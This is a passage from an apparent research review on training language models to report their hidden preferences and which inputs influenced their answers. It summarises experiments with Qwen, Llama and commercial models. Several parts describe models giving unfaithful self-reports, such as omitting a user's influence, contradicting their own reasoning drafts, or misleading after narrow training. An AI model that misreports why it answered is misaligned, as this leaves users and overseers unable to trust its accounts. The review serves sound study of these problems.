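The models can't have imitated a typical buyer, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. But the choices used for fine-tuning could have separately taught a model to choose small condos for Macbeth and to describe him as someone who likes them. Its reports would then be accurate even if they didn't depend on whatever drives its choices. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect.

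### When accurate reports appear

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models, whose activations they could examine. They trained adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They trained these only on choices, not on reports.

| Qwen3-32B | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
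|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.92 | 0.83 |

These figures are correlations. At the earlier checkpoint, the model already chose much as the characters would, but its reports revealed little about how it chose. It later learned to report accurately without any training on such reports. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose almost as well but never learned to report accurately. The 4-billion and 8-billion-weight models even tended to report the opposite of what they did, which Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain.

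They think that accurate reports depend on where in the model the preferences are stored. When they removed the adapter one layer at a time, the behaviour of the checkpoint from later in training changed five or six layers earlier than that of the other checkpoint. They also trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, and it reported its preferences much better than when they trained every layer. Training only later layers gave reports that were useless or worse. This fits the fact that transformers have limited access to results from their late layers.

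The delay may be specific to Qwen. Some training runs of Google's Gemma 4 produced accurate choices and accurate reports at the same time, while others never produced accurate reports. The large early drop in Qwen's accuracy disappeared when the researchers let the model reason before answering, though they tried this in only one training run.

### Comparing a choice with a report

If a model's report depends on the same stored preference as its choice, the two should use many of the same weights. Atkinson and colleagues tested this on 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the preferences of the same new character from the same data, but one started from the earlier checkpoint and the other from the later one. The researchers kept only pairs in which both models chose well and only the model from the later checkpoint reported accurately.

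For each model, they estimated how much every part of the new adapter contributed to choices, and how much it contributed to reports. They compared the two lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common. In an invented adapter with three parts, the contributions to choices might be 4, 3 and 0, and the contributions to reports 0, 3 and 4. Only the middle part matters to both, and the similarity is

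(4×0 + 3×3 + 0×4) / (5×5) = 0.36

Each 5 is the length of one list, the square root of 4² + 3². The real averages were 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others.

These scores only estimate what each part does, so the researchers also switched parts on and off. They kept the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

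This is better evidence against imitation than the accuracy of the reports, because a model that had learned its choices and its descriptions separately would be unlikely to use the same weights for both. The test also works without anyone understanding the report. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so the test can't reliably sort individual models. All the accurate models also started from the later checkpoint, so the difference might come from something else that changed with further training. Comparing 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint removes this problem, but similarity was only weakly correlated with accuracy there (0.197).

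The setting is also very simple. Each preference consists of five numbers that the model has to add up, and Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the test may not work for more complicated reports.

### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

If a model learns only general rules about what influences models, another model should be able to learn them equally well. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared models trained to explain themselves with models trained to explain others. They used three tasks:

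- Describe what kind of text activates a feature. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
- Predict how the output changes when someone replaces some of the model's activations.
- Predict how an answer changes when someone deletes a hint.

In the first task, the researchers fed the feature into the explaining model as if it were a word in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than the other models did, including the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. It also needed only 0.8% as much training data to do about as well as a simple search for the most similar feature with a known description.

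This suggests that the model uses information about itself that the other models lack. But part of the advantage could come from format, because Llama-3.1-8B receives a feature in the form it uses internally, while models with activations of a different size need an extra layer to translate it. Li and colleagues also found that models explain similar models better, so some of the advantage may come from similarity alone, as in Binder and colleagues' experiment.

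The results were less clear on the hint task, which is the closest to giving a reason. Qwen was better at explaining both models, which doesn't fit a simple advantage for self-explanation. But each model explained itself better than it explained the other. This can't be because one model is more predictable, since both would then find that same model easier to explain. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for self-explanation when Llama and Qwen predicted the effects of more varied edits.

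Li and colleagues fine-tune a copy of a model to explain the original, which stays fixed. The copy's reports describe the model as it was before fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether its reports would stay accurate if its own behaviour changed.

### Reports that outgrow their labels

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested exactly that. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and never updated the labels. To limit how much its behaviour changed, they minimised

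total loss = error on the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

where λ sets how strongly the training penalises change. Some behaviour changed anyway. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B both times. The label for this question is that removing the hint would change the answer from A to B. That is now false, and an accurate report would be that the answer stays B.

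When the labels and the model's current behaviour disagreed on new exam questions, the model's reports matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for reports on whether writing a personal story in the first person changed the model's verdict on whether the narrator had behaved badly. It was 63% for reports on whether a user's stated role, such as fiction writer, changed the model's willingness to answer a request.

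A model that had only memorised its labels would have followed them instead. The researchers also report ruling out that the new behaviour was simply easier for any model to predict. When they altered activations to change the model's answer, its explanation tended to change in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the penalty on changes in behaviour, the correlation was 0.53 and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

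In the next experiment, a model learned to answer nonsense questions while it was being trained to explain its answers to real ones. It correctly reported the effect of hints for 90.5% of the nonsense questions, although it had not been trained to explain its answers to those. A model that had not learned the nonsense answers could predict these effects no better than chance.

It is less clear when this kind of training works. Guo and colleagues think the labels have to agree well enough with the model's behaviour throughout training. The effect disappeared when they made 40% of the labels randomly wrong. It remained when they trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which agreed with Qwen's original ones only 53% of the time, but the accuracy of Qwen's reports fell from 88% to 69%. Llama's labels may be less harmful than random errors because they follow a pattern. Guo and colleagues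 also acknowledge that an experiment with different learning rates counted against their hypothesis.

A model could succeed at this task by working out what it would answer without the hint. It would then be consulting itself, but this would show only that the hint affected its answer, not why it relied on the hint. The researchers trained and tested each model on a single kind of influence.

### Telling the user what the answer relied on

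When a model agrees with an answer the user suggested, the user can't tell whether it would have given the same answer anyway. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to report this. They asked each model to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer relied on, or "none".

To find out what the line should be, they ran the model four more times without the information. The information counts as influential if the model gave the answer it points to, but gave that answer at most once in the four runs without it. It counts as non-influential if the model gave the same answer at least three times without it, or didn't follow it in the first place. The researchers left out cases where the model gave the answer in exactly two of the four runs. Here is an invented example in which the user asks for the capital of Australia:

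| User's suggestion | Model's answer | Four answers without the suggestion | Correct last line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Sydney | Canberra, Canberra, Sydney, Canberra | The user's suggestion |
| Canberra | Canberra | Canberra, Canberra, Canberra, Canberra | None |
| Sydney | Canberra | Canberra, Canberra, Sydney, Canberra | None |

If the model writes "none" in the first case, it makes an omission error. If it credits the user in the second, it makes a false-attribution error, even though the suggestion was right. This test resembles the one for a faithful citation, except that it doesn't matter whether the information supports the answer.

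Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates, so a model that always writes "none" or always credits the user scores 0.5. For training, Zhou and colleagues kept each model's reasoning and answer and replaced only the last line with the correct one.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Omissions | False attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
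| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

Eleven commercial models, which the researchers could prompt but not train, scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a larger set of questions. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.79 on the same set. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the user's influence in only 10% of the cases where the user's suggestion had changed its answer. GPT-5 mini reported it in 71% of such cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

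These results look better than they are, because a rule that attributes the answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two match would score between 0.76 and 0.89 without using any information about the model. Models rarely give a particular wrong answer on their own, so if they repeat a wrong suggestion, it probably caused the answer. The fairer test covers only answers that match the suggestion, where this rule scores 0.5. Training still produced substantial gains on this test, raising Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77, Qwen3-14B from 0.68 to 0.82 and the first DeepSeek model from 0.64 to 0.74.

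To check whether the model was only imitating the format, the researchers shuffled the last lines among the training examples. The model trained on the shuffled examples learned the format but scored only 0.50, so the improvement must come from the connection between the labels and the cases. The model trained on the original examples could still have learned general signs of influence, such as how obscure a question is. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect.

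When Qwen3-8B was trained to acknowledge a suggestion in its reasoning trace, it scored 0.74 in the trace but only 0.50 in the final answer. With the successful method, the last line contradicted a draft in the reasoning in 26% of the responses that contained a draft, up from 2% before training.

### How far the training carries over

Zhou and colleagues trained their models on user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI. Qwen3-8B also became better at reporting the influence of two kinds of information that were not used in training. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 when a tag before the question contained an answer, and from 0.68 to 0.79 when the user claimed to be an expert. In one case, the model gave a wrong answer only because the user claimed to be an expert. After training, it gave the same answer but acknowledged relying on the claim.

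Different wording reduced these gains to 0.04 for the tag and 0.08 for the expert. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the model's score for crediting search results from 0.72 to 0.53. The model had apparently learned to credit either the user or nothing. A model trained this way could mislead people more than an untrained one if its developer tests it only on user suggestions.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out explanations and is rewarded for good ones. They inserted either an extra word or an opinion into a question. In one example, a story says that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the extra word is "secretly". To earn a reward, the explanation must mention the word if it changes the model's view of Jordan's motive and leave it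 out otherwise.

After training, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and it reached 0.691 on new sets of questions. Training on one kind of insertion, extra words or opinions, hardly helped with the other, except that Llama-3.1-8B reached a correlation of 0.178 on opinions after training on extra words.

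There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether an insertion had changed their answer, and the paper reports identical scores for both methods on opinions, to three decimal places, so one set may be a copying error. They took their labels from the original model, so they warn that some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the labels.

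Cheah and colleagues found that models trained to answer yes or no didn't mention the influence when they explained themselves. Zhou and colleagues succeeded by training the statement that the user reads, which partly explains the different results. The form of training may matter too. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared the parts of the input that influenced an answer with those that influenced its explanation. The 2025 version of the paper describes a collection of over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations for this purpose.

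Training models on pairs of better and worse explanations brought the words that influenced their explanations closer to those that influenced their answers, including in new subject areas, without making the answers less accurate. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data had a much smaller effect. However, this doesn't show that the models became better at stating their reasons, because an explanation can depend on the same words as the answer without telling the reader that those words mattered.

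Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested whether training carries over from one style of explanation to another. They blanked out the words of a text one at a time, measured how much less probable the model's classification became, and treated the word with the largest effect as the correct explanation. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, that word might be "hate". They trained models to name this word, to blank it out, or to replace it so that the classification would change.

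An explanation passed if following it changed the classification. Training raised the pass rate from 14.0% to 25.5% for a 13-billion-weight model that named the decisive word in short social media posts. That is still low, but the explanations used for training passed only 30.4% of the time, because removing a single word often doesn't change the classification. Across all tasks and styles, most scores improved and a few fell.

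Training a model to name the word also made it better at blanking out or replacing words. On new classification tasks, only its ability to name words improved reliably, and the gains were small. Doi and colleagues found that training on the social media posts improved this ability by 7.2 percentage points for pairs of sentences and 4.4 for news topics.

Together, the experiments suggest that training carries over fairly well to new questions of a familiar kind, but much less reliably to new kinds of influence. A developer would therefore have to anticipate most of the influences that matter, which is also the weakness of tests that use planted hints.

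### Inputs and long-held beliefs

Most of this training teaches a model to report whether some part of its input affected its answer. The neurologist agent, for example, could be trained to report whether a summary of the 2008 study in its prompt changed its verdict. The role and the summary would probably be in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions. Even this limited reporting might be difficult to train, since training barely improved Qwen3-8B's reports about answers placed in the system prompt (from 0.62 to 0.63).

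The hidden-preference experiments come closer to explaining a belief, because the models learned the preferences in training and applied them to many choices. But a model that reports giving ceiling height a weight of 80 describes how it chooses without explaining why it has that preference. The model has no further reason it could report, because the researchers picked the weight at random.

If GPT-4o's scepticism about PANDAS came from its training, researchers could not produce the label by deleting a sentence from the prompt. To train a model to report the reasons for such a belief, they would need models in which they know that one belief depends on another. They could try to create these with invented documents, for instance by teaching a model to doubt a diagnosis because a certain antibody is missing. They would have to confirm that the doubt weakens when the model learns that the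 antibody is present before training it to report the dependence. None of these studies tried this.
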